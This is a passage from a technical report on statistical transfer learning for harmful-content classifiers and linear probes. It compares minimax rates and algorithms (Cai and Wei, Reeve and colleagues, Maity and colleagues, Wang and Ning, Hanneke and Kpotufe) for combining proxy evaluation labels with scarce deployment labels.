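Under covariate shift, a vote in which every label counted equally was optimal. Cai and Wei's classifier also takes a vote among neighbours, but it weights the two samples differently. To classify a conversation x when β and γ are known:

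1. Compute the effective sample size N and set δ = N^(−β/(2β+d)). This is roughly the weakest deployment signal that the data can resolve. In the running example with γ = 2, N is 964 and δ is 0.18.
2. Take the nearest n_Q δ^(d/β) deployment conversations and the nearest n_P δ^(d/β) proxy conversations, here 16 and 322. Both groups come from neighbourhoods of similar radius.
3. Give each deployment label the weight δ and each proxy label the weight δ^γ, here 0.18 and 0.032.
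4. Flag x if the weighted share of harmful labels exceeds 1/2.

The weights are proportional to the signals that the two kinds of label carry in the hardest cases, which maximises the signal-to-noise ratio of a sum of independent votes. Here the 16 deployment labels alone have a ratio of 0.72, ignoring constants. Adding the 322 proxy labels with equal weights leaves it at 0.72, because the extra noise cancels the extra signal, while the optimal weights raise it to 0.92. At γ = 3, equal weights would reduce the ratio from 0.91 to 0.36. A developer who merges the two datasets and weights every label equally can therefore lose accuracy even when each proxy label is more likely than not to match the correct decision.

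The proof uses only whether the weighted share is above or below 1/2. The share does not estimate η_Q, or η_P either, since η_P may vary abruptly within the neighbourhood. If the deployment signal at x is more than a few times δ, smoothness keeps η_Q on the same side of 1/2 at all the neighbours, and the second and third assumptions then put η_P on that side at every proxy neighbour, by at least a known amount. The chance of a wrong decision at x falls exponentially as the signal grows relative to δ. Cai and Wei divide the traffic into layers where the signal is up to δ, from δ to 2δ, from 2δ to 4δ, and so on. The margin condition limits the traffic in each layer, the exponential decline makes the later layers negligible, and the first layer contributes about δ · δ^α, which is the minimax rate.

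Developers seldom deploy nearest-neighbour votes. Chen and Feng show that correctly tuned Gaussian support vector machines, which minimise a weighted training loss, reach the same rate for γ below 1, under somewhat stronger conditions.

### Choosing the neighbourhood from the data

In practice, β and γ are unknown. Cai and Wei therefore adapt Lepski's method from regression. Like the adaptive vote under covariate shift, the method enlarges the neighbourhood until the evidence is conclusive. Because it stops at that point, it does not require knowing how fast the distortion grows.

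Their version ranks all 10,500 labelled conversations by distance from x and adds them one at a time. Suppose that k_P proxy and k_Q deployment conversations are in so far, with shares p and q of harmful labels. If p and q are on the same side of 1/2, the signal-to-noise index is

k_P (p − 1/2)² + k_Q (q − 1/2)²

and if they are on opposite sides, it is the larger of the two terms. The index is the best squared ratio of signal to noise that any weighting of the two samples could produce, so the method needs no weights in advance. It stops when the index exceeds (d+3) log(n_P + n_Q) and flags x if √k_P (p − 1/2) + √k_Q (q − 1/2) is at least zero. If the index never gets that high, the method uses the k at which it was largest.

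The threshold is high enough that, with probability at least 1 − 2/(n_P + n_Q)², no weighted average exceeds it by chance alone, for any x or any number of neighbours. At realistic sample sizes, the method needs many neighbours to reach it. In the running example the threshold is about 46, so even if every neighbour has the label "harmful", the method examines 186 of them before it stops.

When β and γ are unknown, log(n_P + n_Q) divides both sample sizes in the rate. The 10,000 proxy labels and 500 deployment labels then count as about 1,080 and 54, which at γ = 2 raises the rate from 0.032 to 0.079, still ignoring constants. The rate for Lepski's method on the 500 deployment labels alone rises similarly, from 0.045 to 0.11, so the proportional gain from the proxy labels is about the same as before. Outside this model, adapting to unknown parameters can worsen the rate by far more than a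 logarithmic factor.

Because the method chooses neighbours and weights separately for each conversation, it also adapts when β and γ vary across the input space. For example, crowd labels might be nearly as good as expert ones on requests for weapons but much weaker on veiled threats. Cai and Wei prove that the method's rate at each input is within a logarithmic factor of the best rate, given the local smoothness and relative signal exponent.

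### Simulations and a real dataset

Cai and Wei simulated two-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a square, with η_Q between 0.47 and 0.53, so even the best classifier would be wrong almost half the time. They used 1,000 deployment labels, between 50 and 3,200 proxy labels, and γ = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.35. In this design, an input with η_Q = 0.503 has η_P of about 0.513 at γ = 0.35.

Both the weighted and adaptive classifiers improved on their deployment-only counterparts as n_P grew, with larger gains for smaller γ. According to the minimax rate, 3,200 proxy labels should reduce the excess risk to about 27% of the deployment-only level at γ = 0.7 and 8% at γ = 0.35. Cai and Wei write that the simulations and the theory for the weighted classifier "matched to some extent". All three values of γ are below 1, so the simulations test proxy labels better than deployment labels, not the weak crowd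 labels that motivate the model.

The real application classifies locations as farm or forest from a satellite vegetation index recorded over 2014–2015. Volunteers on OpenStreetMap supplied many error-prone labels, and experts supplied a few accurate ones. Cai and Wei trained on 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 volunteer labels, and tested on 166 other expert labels. They call the expert data the source and the volunteer data the target, but the algorithm treats both samples alike. In this report's terms, the volunteer labels are the proxy data because the test set has expert labels.

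The adaptive classifier was more accurate than Lepski's method applied to either the merged data or the volunteer labels alone, especially with 100 to 400 volunteer labels. The comparison omits a classifier trained on the 50 expert labels alone, so it shows that weighting beat plain merging but not that the volunteer labels helped. With 166 test labels, an accuracy between 50% and 90% has a standard error of two to four percentage points.

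### Several proxy sources

A developer may have crowd labels, labels from a language model and labels from an older policy, each with its own relative signal exponent. Cai and Wei show that their contributions add. With sources of size n_i and exponent γ_i, the effective sample size is

n_Q + Σ n_i^((2β+d)/(2γ_i β+d))

If 5,000 of the proxy labels have γ = 1 and the other 5,000 have γ = 2, the first group is worth 5,000 deployment labels and the second is worth 292. The second group adds little, but it does not reduce the value of the first if the classifier weights the two groups separately.

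The adaptive method needs one change. At each step it computes k_i (p_i − 1/2)² for every source and for the deployment sample, then totals the terms separately for the samples that lean towards "harmful" and those that lean towards "harmless". It stops when the larger total passes the threshold and chooses that total's label. In simulations with three sources of equal size and γ of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, this method did better than Lepski's method on the deployment data alone.

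### When the proxy probabilities are smooth too

Cai and Wei's rate allows η_P to be as rough as the signal condition permits. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, add the assumption that η_P has a smoothness exponent of its own, β_P, and write β_Q for that of η_Q. Both exponents are at most 1. They find a phase transition at β_P = γβ_Q. Below it, the rate stays as Cai and Wei found it. Above it, the rate with proxy labels alone improves to

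n_P^(−(1+α)β_P/(γ(2β_P+d)))

When η_P is smooth, the developer can estimate it to within about t = n_P^(−β_P/(2β_P+d)). The resulting classifier errs mostly where the proxy signal is below t. By the signal condition, the deployment signal at those inputs is below about t^(1/γ). The margin condition then implies an excess risk of order t^((1+α)/γ), which is the rate above.

With γ = 0.5, β_P = β_Q = 1, d = 2 and 10,000 proxy labels, t is 0.1 and the relevant deployment signal is 0.01. If α = 1/2, the excess risk is of order 0.001, compared with 0.01 if η_P can be rough. α cannot be 1 here if there is an ordinary boundary, because a smooth η_P makes η_Q flat near 1/2, so more deployment inputs have η_Q close to 1/2. In the standard case of β_Q = 1, weak proxies (γ ≥ 1) gain nothing from the smoothness of η_P, because β_P cannot exceed γβ_Q.

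When deployment labels are added, Liu and colleagues need the proxy signal to lie between C|η_Q − 1/2|^γ and |η_Q − 1/2|^γ/C. Under that condition, the rate above the transition is Cai and Wei's formula with β_P/γ in place of β. Without the upper limit on the proxy signal, Liu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the rate don't match.

They also simplify the adaptive algorithm by enlarging the two neighbourhoods in fixed proportion to the sample sizes. This almost halves the number of steps when the samples are the same size, but saves only about 5% when they contain 10,000 and 500 points. It also squares the logarithmic factor. In simulations with γ = 0.6 and 2,000 deployment labels, the simplified version was about as accurate as Cai and Wei's. Plain nearest neighbours on the merged data did nearly as well when one sample was much larger, but clearly worse with 1,000 proxy labels.

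Liu and colleagues split a dataset of 690 Australian credit applications by a binary attribute into 468 proxy cases and 222 deployment cases. With 100 deployment labels for training, accuracy over 100 random splits averaged 52.4% for deployment data alone, 56.2% for merged data, 56.6% for Cai and Wei's method and 57.5% for their own method. Most of the gain came from pooling rather than from the weights. But 383 of the 690 applications have the more common outcome, so always predicting it would be right 55.5% of the time on the full dataset, and none of these classifiers had learned much.

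### The assumption that rules out harm

In Cai and Wei's rate, adding proxy labels never worsens the guarantee. Poor weights can lose the benefit of the deployment labels, as equal weights do at γ = 3, but the proxy data can't harm a suitably weighted vote because, by assumption, η_P is never on the wrong side of 1/2.

Cai and Wei defend the hypothesis for crowd work by saying that workers should do no worse than random guessing. But the hypothesis has to hold for every conversation, not just on average. Crowd workers who are right 90% of the time overall may still mistake most requests in an unfamiliar slang for harmless chat, and collecting more crowd labels would never reveal the error.

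The adaptive classifier offers little protection in such a case. Suppose that 52 of the 58 nearest deployment labels are "harmful" but only 30% of the 1,158 nearest proxy labels are. The proxy term in the index has just passed the threshold of 46, while the deployment term is about 9 and could not exceed 14.5 even if all 58 labels agreed. The method therefore stops and classifies the conversation as harmless. Following the stronger evidence would be sensible if η_P and η_Q were on the same side of 1/2, because the conflict would then have to be due to chance. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (Wang and Ning, 2025) counts Cai and Wei's model among those that leave the best decision rule unchanged, and lists several later models that let the proxy favor the wrong label.

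## Posterior drift that moves the decision boundary

When evaluators apply a stricter policy than deployment reviewers, the proxy labels favor the wrong decision on conversations that only the stricter policy counts as harmful. Suppose both groups rate severity from 1 to 5 and have the same distribution of ratings for any given conversation. Evaluators label a conversation harmful at 3 or above, and deployment reviewers at 4 or above. If 60% of the ratings for a conversation are at least 3 and 40% are at least 4, then η_P = 0.6 and η_Q = 0.4. The majority label is "harmful" in the evaluations and "harmless" in the traffic. This violates Cai and Wei's assumption that η_P and η_Q never fall on opposite sides of 1/2.

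Safety labels vary in this way. The moderation benchmark in *FlexGuard* (2026) covers three levels of strictness, because enforcement differs between deployments and changes over time. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). They agreed much less on whether individual responses were harmful or safe. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of prompts received a different binary label when annotators labelled them again, although these were borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

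If the two groups differ only in their threshold, the proxy labels are still very useful, because they rank conversations correctly and only the cutoff is wrong. Suppose the ratings for each conversation follow a normal distribution and the two thresholds are half a standard deviation apart. Then η_P is about 0.69 where η_Q = 1/2. A developer who knew that value could flag conversations with η_P above 0.69 and learn everything else from the evaluations.

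### Cells and transfer functions

Reeve and colleagues generalise this idea. In their model, a decision tree divides the inputs into L cells, each split comparing one coordinate with a fixed value. Every cell has a transfer function g from [0, 1] to [0, 1] such that

|η_P(x) − g(η_Q(x))| ≤ Δ for every x in the cell

(g(z) − g(1/2)) / (z − 1/2) ≥ φ for every z other than 1/2

for some φ between 0 and 1. By the first condition, η_P depends on the conversation only through η_Q, up to a misfit of Δ. By the second, g rises through its value at 1/2 with a slope of at least φ. When Δ = 0, η_P is therefore above g(1/2) exactly where η_Q is above 1/2, which makes g(1/2) the correct cut for the proxy probabilities in that cell. In the threshold example there is one cell, with Δ = 0, a cut of 0.69 and φ of about 0.62.

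If the cut is 1/2 in every cell and Δ = 0, the model satisfies Cai and Wei's signal condition with γ = 1. The slope also limits how far the cut can move, because g cannot leave [0, 1]: g(1/2) is within (1 − φ)/2 of 1/2. Labels that are systematically reversed fall outside the model, since g must rise. (Reweighting can't fully exploit such labels either, as Chen and Feng prove for support vector machines with nonnegative weights.)

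One of Reeve and colleagues' examples is a tax agency that runs a crude fraud screen on most returns and formally audits a random sample. A developer is in the same position if an automated first pass supplies the cheap labels. Suppose the first pass flags a share a of harmful conversations and a share b of harmless ones. Then

η_P = b + (a − b) η_Q

so the slope is a − b and the cut is (a + b)/2. If the first pass catches 80% of harmful conversations in English and 50% in other languages, with 10% false alarms in both, the cuts are 0.45 and 0.30. The model then needs two cells, and φ is 0.4, the smaller of the two slopes. Any slang that the first pass misses unusually often adds to Δ.

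### The rate, term by term

Reeve and colleagues keep the smoothness and margin conditions on η_Q and need neither for η_P. Under the strong density assumption, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their minimax rate is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the deployment-only rate, n_Q^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), which a developer can always get by ignoring the proxy labels. The second is the rate for borrowing:

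(φ² n_P)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + min{(L/n_Q)^((1+α)/(2+α)), (1 − φ)^(1+α)} + (Δ/φ)^(1+α)

The first term is the error from learning η_P, and it is the usual rate with φ²n_P labels. A slope of φ can multiply every signal by φ, as uniform crowd errors do. In the threshold example, 10,000 proxy labels count as about 3,800, and the term is 0.016 when β = α = 1 and d = 2.

**Learning the cells and cuts.** The second term depends on the number of deployment labels, and adding proxy labels does not reduce it. To prove this, Reeve and colleagues construct cases in which η_Q is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε in a hard region of each cell, while η_P is 1/2 + ε there in both cases. The transfer function accounts for the difference, so the proxy samples have the same distribution in both cases, which can be distinguished only by using deployment labels.

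The margin condition allows these hard regions to hold a share ε^α of the traffic, which puts about n_Q ε^α/L deployment labels in each. Telling whether a region's label probability is 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² labels. These two counts are equal when ε = (L/n_Q)^(1/(2+α)), and the excess risk is then ε^α · ε, the second term. With one cell and 500 labels, ε is 0.126, the hard region contains 63 deployment labels, and the excess risk is 0.016.

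The other term in the minimum, (1 − φ)^(1+α), comes from leaving the cut at 1/2. With one cell, leaving it there is better only if φ is above about 0.87. The term also shows why this model needs some deployment labels. Under covariate shift with finite κ, or under Cai and Wei's assumptions, a large enough proxy sample drives the excess risk to zero without deployment labels, but it doesn't when the cut is unknown.

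The third term, which comes from misfit, contains neither sample size. In the construction behind it, η_P is exactly 1/2 wherever η_Q is within Δ/φ of 1/2, which a misfit of Δ allows. Proxy labels there are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so collecting more of them gives no information about the right decision. By the margin condition, up to about (Δ/φ)^α of the traffic can lie in this band, and each wrong decision adds up to about Δ/φ to the excess error. Once this term dominates, the only way to improve the guarantee is to collect enough deployment labels to do without the proxy.

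The table adds up the three terms for the threshold example. The deployment-only rate, for comparison, is 0.045.

| Cells | Learning η_P | Learning cells and cuts | Total if Δ = 0 | Total if Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.069 |

Each term has its own unknown constant, so the totals show which term matters most, not exactly where borrowing stops paying.

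Reeve and colleagues give two conditions for proxy data to help when proxy and deployment inputs have similar distributions. First, φ²n_P must be much larger than n_Q. With 10,000 proxy labels and 500 deployment labels, φ must therefore be well above 0.22. Second, the number of cells, L, must be small enough. In the general regime, where the traffic density may approach zero, and with α = β = 1 and Δ = 0, L must be much smaller than n_Q^(d/(d+3)). For 500 deployment labels, this bound is about 12 in two dimensions and 119 in ten.

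In higher dimensions, borrowing can help even with more cells, because the error from learning the cuts doesn't depend on d (apart from a logarithm), while the deployment-only rate gets much worse. But borrowing may still give a poor result even when it beats using deployment labels alone. In ten dimensions, the rate for learning η_P is about 0.28, against 0.38 for deployment labels alone.

Reeve and colleagues' full theorem also covers inputs that are rare in the proxy data. It uses the share of traffic that falls where proxy data are thin, instead of the coverage exponent κ. Suppose η_P = η_Q, traffic is spread evenly over a square, and the proxy density falls to zero at one corner as the square of the distance from it. Then κ = 2, and Kpotufe and Martinet's rate for 10,000 proxy labels alone is 0.046. Reeve and colleagues' rate is 0.025, which is lower because it accounts for how little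 traffic lies near the corner.

### How their algorithm finds the cuts

The algorithm needs only the two samples as input. With 500 deployment labels, it works as follows:

1. Split the deployment labels into two halves of 250.
2. Take a candidate tree, which is a division into cells with a cut for each. To classify a conversation x, go through its nearest proxy conversations, subtract from each label the cut of the cell that the neighbour is in, and average the results. Flag x if the average is at least zero. The number of neighbours k increases until the average is larger in size than σ/√k, where σ sets how much evidence is enough.
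3. Among all trees with L cells, keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the first half of the deployment labels. Do this for each L up to n_Q and for many values of σ, and include the option of a cut at 1/2 everywhere.
4. Train ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers on the first half alone.
5. From all these classifiers, choose the one with the fewest errors on the second half.

Step 2 uses the plentiful proxy labels for the nonparametric estimation, and step 3 uses the scarce deployment labels only to place the cuts. Step 5 protects against a bad proxy. It requires some deployment labels, but this affects the rate only when φ is very close to 1. The method achieves the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

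Those factors are large at this scale. A single cell has 10,001 candidate cuts, and the logarithm of that number is 9.2. With 250 labels, the second term becomes (9.2/250)^(2/3), or 0.11, instead of 0.016. For two cells in two dimensions, the proof's count of candidate trees raises the term to 0.31. A developer with 500 labels would do better to try a few plausible cuts than to search over all trees.

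Reeve and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in two dimensions with 100 deployment labels, limiting the search to one or two cells. In the harder design, the transfer function lowers η_Q by 1/4 in one half of the square and raises it by 1/4 in the other. The best possible error is 18.2%. The error averaged 30.3% with deployment labels alone. Adding 1,000 proxy labels reduced it to 24.2%, compared with 27.6% when the same algorithm treated the merged data as all deployment data.

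Merging therefore helped even though the cuts were off by a quarter, because in this design, at these sample sizes, noise added more error than the misplaced boundary did. A classifier that knew η_P perfectly and kept the cut at 1/2 would have an error of about 22.5%, lower than any of the three results. With far more proxy data the order would change, because the merged classifier would level off near 22.5% while the corrected one could keep improving towards 18.2%.

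### A linear adjustment on the log-odds scale

Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, assume a formula for the difference between η_P and η_Q:

log(η_Q/(1 − η_Q)) = log(η_P/(1 − η_P)) + b · T(x)

T(x) is a list of J features that the developer chooses, and b contains J unknown coefficients. If T(x) is the constant 1, the whole difference is one number. A change in the base rate of harm has this form. The threshold example nearly does too, since the formula gives η_P to within about 0.02 everywhere when the constant is chosen to match at η_Q = 1/2. A developer who knows that the evaluation policy was stricter on some topics can add an indicator for each topic.

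The method has two steps. The developer first estimates η_P from the proxy data by any method, then fits b by logistic regression on the deployment labels, with the estimated proxy log-odds as a fixed starting point. If η_P has smoothness β and the proxy density satisfies the strong density assumption, the minimax rate is, up to a logarithmic factor,

(n_P^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(J/n_Q))^(1+α)

In the running example with J = 1, this is (0.10 + 0.045)², or 0.021. With unlimited proxy labels it would be 0.002, whereas one unknown cut in Reeve and colleagues' model still adds 0.016. The difference arises because the formula uses a single coefficient to shift all the log-odds. Even a deployment label on a fairly clear case helps to estimate that coefficient, so all 500 labels contribute, whereas in Reeve and colleagues' lower bound only the 63 labels in the hard region help to place the cut.

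If b were zero, merging the data would give a rate of about 0.01, with no separate error from estimating the adjustment. Maity and colleagues claim that no method can adapt to this case. They argue from an example in which η_P is 1/2 everywhere and T(x) = 1, so every deployment label is a coin toss with unknown bias p. Proxy labels carry no information about p, and n_Q deployment labels determine it only to within about 1/√n_Q, whether or not p is 1/2. They conclude that the excess risk cannot go to zero as n_P grows while n_Q stays fixed.

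The example does not quite prove this, because when p is exactly 1/2, flagging and passing are equally good and every classifier has zero excess risk. It does show that 500 labels cannot reliably distinguish no drift from a drift that moves p to 0.52, and no method can guarantee the merged-data rate in both cases. A developer could still set b to zero unless the deployment labels clearly contradict it. That should nearly recover the merged-data rate when there is no drift, but the rate would be worse by a logarithmic factor when the drift is small but real.

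Maity and colleagues used the method to predict ten-year mortality in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 233,810 White participants as the proxy sample and 10,699 Asian participants as the deployment sample. They kept the interactions between predictors from a logistic regression on the proxy data and refitted only the main effects. On Asian participants, the adjusted model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for deaths and for survivors) of 0.745, compared with 0.728 for the unadjusted proxy model and 0.701 for a model trained on Asian participants alone.

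Their random forests show more clearly what the adjustment changed. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.761, but the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases regardless of the cutoff, stayed at 0.814. The gain came from moving the cutoff, which raised the share of deaths detected from 50% to 82% but lowered the share of survivors correctly classified from 84% to 70%. All the reported detection rates for deaths among Asian participants are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the test set had only about 50 such deaths, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

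### Moving the boundary itself

Wang and Ning model only the decision, not the probabilities. They assume that the region to flag under P becomes the region to flag on the traffic after a transformation of known type, such as a translation or rotation, with J unknown parameters. The match may be off by up to a distance w. For a linear probe, a translation only changes the threshold on the probe's score, so J is effectively 1.

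Their algorithm trains a support vector machine on the proxy data, then uses half the deployment labels to find the transformation that makes the fewest errors. It trains a second support vector machine on the same half alone. It then uses the other half to choose among the transformed proxy classifier, the original proxy classifier and the deployment-only one. Because the original classifier is a candidate, the only extra error when the boundary hasn't moved comes from this final choice.

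The bound for the transformed classifier has three parts:

- an error from learning the proxy boundary
- (J log n_Q / n_Q)^((1+α)/(2+α)) for finding the transformation, the same power as for Reeve and colleagues' cells
- w^ζ for the inexact match, where ζ is larger when less traffic with a clear label lies close to the boundary (ζ = 2 if traffic is evenly spread and η_Q rises steadily through 1/2)

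The last part, like Reeve and colleagues' misfit term, does not fall with more data. Because w measures the worst mismatch anywhere, even one rare kind of harmful conversation, far from everything the evaluators flagged, is enough to make w, and so this part, large.

This is only an upper bound, and the part for the proxy boundary seems loose. With evenly spread inputs in two dimensions and probabilities that rise steadily through 1/2, that part is about n_P^(−1/6), while the bound for the deployment-only machine is n_Q^(−1/3). Using proxy data would then improve the guarantee only if n_P exceeded n_Q², which is 250,000 for 500 deployment labels.

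In simulations, the method needed much less data. With 2,000 proxy and 400 deployment labels in five dimensions, it had lower error in most settings than merging the data or using either sample alone. It also usually beat Maity and colleagues' adjustment and the method of *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (2023). *Robust Transfer Learning* allows the best classifiers for the two populations to differ but limits the risk from regions where the proxy is weak or wrong. However, two of the three main designs satisfied Wang and Ning's assumption exactly, and the method was given the right type of transformation. Wang and Ning acknowledge that this type is hard to know in practice, and suggest trying simple ones and comparing their errors on test data.

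### How many deployment labels each correction needs

The last column of the table lists the number of deployment labels needed to reduce the excess risk from learning the correction to 0.01 when α = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the running example, a classifier trained on deployment labels alone would need 10,000 of them to reach the same level.

| Model | What the developer must know | What deployment labels must supply | If the model is slightly wrong | Labels for 0.01 |
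|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeve and colleagues | η_P rises with η_Q within each cell | L cells and their cuts | Adds (Δ/φ)^(1+α) | 1,000 × L |
| Maity and colleagues | The features in T(x) and the log-odds formula | J coefficients | No guarantee | 100 × J |
| Wang and Ning | The type of transformation | J parameters | Adds w^ζ | 1,000 × J |

Maity and colleagues' correction needs the fewest labels because it makes the strongest assumptions. Suppose the evaluators were stricter than the deployment reviewers on weapons and more lenient on self-harm. A developer who knows this can include both topics in T(x) and estimate two coefficients from about 200 labels. Without that knowledge, finding the two cells and their cuts would take about 2,000. A developer who overlooks the difference and fits a single constant gets an average of the two corrections, which may be wrong for both topics. The theorem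 does not bound the resulting error, because it requires the formula to hold exactly.

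## Transfer within a fixed family of classifiers

The methods so far could fit a decision boundary of almost any shape, but many safety monitors are more limited. A linear probe, for example, computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and flags the conversation if the sum passes a threshold, so training can only choose the weights and the threshold. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that for restricted classifiers like this, the value of proxy labels depends on the family of classifiers as well as on P and Q.

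The VC dimension of a family, d_H, measures its complexity as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a single score, d_H = 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. For linear probes that read k numbers, d_H = k + 1.

Fixing the family also changes the definition of excess risk, which is now a classifier's error minus the error of the best classifier in the family. That best classifier may be much worse than the Bayes classifier. E_P(h) denotes the excess risk of h on the evaluations, and E_Q(h) denotes its excess risk on the traffic. A probe with E_Q(h) = 0 is still a poor monitor if no linear probe can separate harmful from harmless conversations.

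### From proxy risk to deployment risk

With enough evaluation data, a developer can make E_P small. The risk transfer exponent ρ describes how much this helps on the traffic. (It is unrelated to the distance ρ in Wang and colleagues' result on approximate manifolds.) The pair (P, Q) has exponent ρ for a family if, for some constant C,

E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h) for every h in the family

As with κ, ρ is the smallest value that works. If C = 1, a probe with a proxy excess risk of 0.01 has a deployment excess risk of at most 0.01 when ρ = 1, 0.1 when ρ = 2 and 0.32 when ρ = 4.

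Hanneke and Kpotufe also need a noise condition, which requires a classifier that is nearly as good as the best one to make nearly the same decisions:

share of evaluations on which h and the best proxy classifier disagree ≤ c · E_P(h)^(ν_P)

The same condition holds on the traffic with exponent ν_Q. These noise exponents, written β_P and β_Q in the paper, lie between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0 imposes no restriction, and noise-free labels give an exponent of 1. If the family contains the Bayes classifier, a margin exponent α corresponds to ν = α/(1+α), so α = 1 in the running example gives ν = 1/2.

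The noise exponent determines how fast a probe can learn from one dataset. Only the conversations on which h and the best classifier disagree help tell them apart, and these make up a fraction of about E_P^(ν_P) of the proxy data. The random error in the comparison is therefore of order √(E_P^(ν_P) · d_H/n_P). Setting E_P equal to this error and solving gives (d_H/n_P)^(1/(2−ν_P)), the smallest proxy excess risk that training can reliably reach. Raising this to the power 1/ρ converts it into deployment excess risk.

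### The smaller of two rates

With both samples, no method can guarantee an excess risk on the traffic below a constant times the smaller of

(d_H/n_P)^(1/((2−ν_P)ρ)) and (d_H/n_Q)^(1/(2−ν_Q))

The lower bound requires d_H ≥ 9, ρ ≥ 1 and noise exponents below 1. A method that does not need ρ as an input matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

A learner using only the proxy labels can achieve the first rate, and one using only the deployment labels can achieve the second. A learner who knew which sample was more useful could therefore discard the other and lose at most a constant factor in the rate.

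In place of the cells in the earlier lower bounds, the proof uses d_H − 1 hard inputs, which the family can label in every possible way. They make up a share ε^(ν_Q) of the traffic, and the deployment signal at each is of order ε^(1−ν_Q), so getting them all wrong costs about ε. On the evaluations, the shares and signals are such that the same mistakes cost about ε^ρ. The two samples together carry information of order

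n_P ε^(ρ(2−ν_P)) + n_Q ε^(2−ν_Q)

about which hard inputs are harmful. While this sum is well below d_H, no method can work out the pattern. The sum is at most twice its larger term, so removing the less informative sample at most halves the information.

Suppose a probe takes nine numbers as input, so d_H = 10, and ν_P = ν_Q = 1/2. The 500 deployment labels alone give a rate of (10/500)^(2/3), or 0.074. The table shows what 10,000 proxy labels add, ignoring constants. The last column uses the sum of the effective sample sizes.

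| ρ | Rate from proxy labels alone | Worth in deployment labels | Rate from the better sample | Rate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.046 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 316 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 100 | 0.074 | 0.065 |

The deployment sample is the better one when ρ exceeds about 1.8. Adding the weaker sample can at most double the effective sample size, which here improves the rate by a factor of at most 1.6. The same arithmetic applies to the effective sample sizes under covariate shift and under Cai and Wei's form of posterior drift. A factor of 1.6 might still matter to a developer, and because the theorem leaves constants open, it is compatible with the gain McKenzie and colleagues found from training probes on both kinds of data. Choosing the wrong sample makes a bigger difference. At ρ = 1, a developer who ignores the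 proxy labels gets 0.074 instead of 0.010.

Cleaner proxy labels help too. If ρ stays at 1 but the evaluation labels have ν_P = 1, the proxy rate falls from 0.010 to 0.001.

A fixed family also makes high dimension less of a problem, because d_H multiplies the number of labels needed instead of entering the exponent. With 4,096 activations and α = β = 1, the nonparametric rate from the deployment-only benchmark reaches 0.1 at about 10^2049 labels. For a linear probe with ν = 1/2, it takes about 130,000, which is still far more than most developers have. Probes often work with fewer labels, perhaps because training penalises large weights and activations vary mostly in a few directions, neither of which the VC dimension takes into account.

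### What makes ρ large or small

Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples have noise-free labels, so excess risk is just the share of conversations that a classifier gets wrong.

In one example, the evaluations and the traffic don't overlap. The inputs lie on two spheres of different radius around the origin, and the family consists of linear separators through the origin. Each separator cuts both spheres in the same proportions, so its error is the same on both, and ρ = 1 with C = 1. Because no traffic has evaluation data nearby, the coverage exponent κ is infinite and importance weights don't exist. A probe could transfer this well if production prompts lengthened the activation vectors without changing their direction. But this depends on the family extrapolating correctly, and Google DeepMind's probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

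In the next example, each classifier is a threshold on a single score, and the correct threshold is 0. The traffic is uniform around 0, but just above 0 the evaluation density is proportional to t^(ρ−1), so evaluations are scarce there. A classifier with its threshold at a small t > 0 misclassifies a share of the traffic proportional to t but only a share of the evaluations proportional to t^ρ, so the transfer exponent is ρ. With ρ = 2, the 10,000 proxy labels give a deployment error of order 0.01, while the 500 deployment labels give one of order 0.002.

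In the opposite direction, from traffic to evaluations, the exponent is 1. No symmetric distance between P and Q can capture this difference.

For this density, κ = ρ − 1, but the equality fails if the scarce region moves away from the boundary. If evaluations are scarce around a score of 0.8 and plentiful near the boundary, κ is still above 0 but ρ is 1, because a threshold near 0.8 would make many errors on the evaluations and would not be selected in training.

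A gap far from the boundary can still matter for a richer family. Suppose scores run up to 1 and evaluations become sparse near 1. If the family also contains intervals, which flag only scores between two limits, an upper limit slightly below 1 adds little error on the evaluations, and ρ rises. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) studies the choice between families, using thresholds and intervals. According to Chen and Feng's summary of the result, a learner who must choose the family from the data can have a worse rate than one who already knows the right choice.

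Proxy data can also be better than deployment data. If the evaluation density rises towards the boundary as |t|^(ρ−1) with ρ below 1, the deployment error falls as n_P^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 1/2, about 22 proxy labels match the 500 deployment labels, ignoring constants. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. This seems a good reason to write borderline evaluation prompts, but the example assumes noise-free labels, and borderline conversations are usually the ones reviewers disagree on.

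### Divergence bounds

Earlier theory summarised the difference between P and Q in a single distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider every pair of classifiers in the family and compare how often the two disagree on the evaluations with how often they disagree on the traffic. Let D be the largest difference, which is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. Then, for every h in the family,

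deployment error of h ≤ proxy error of h + D + λ

where λ is the smallest sum of proxy error and deployment error that any single member achieves.

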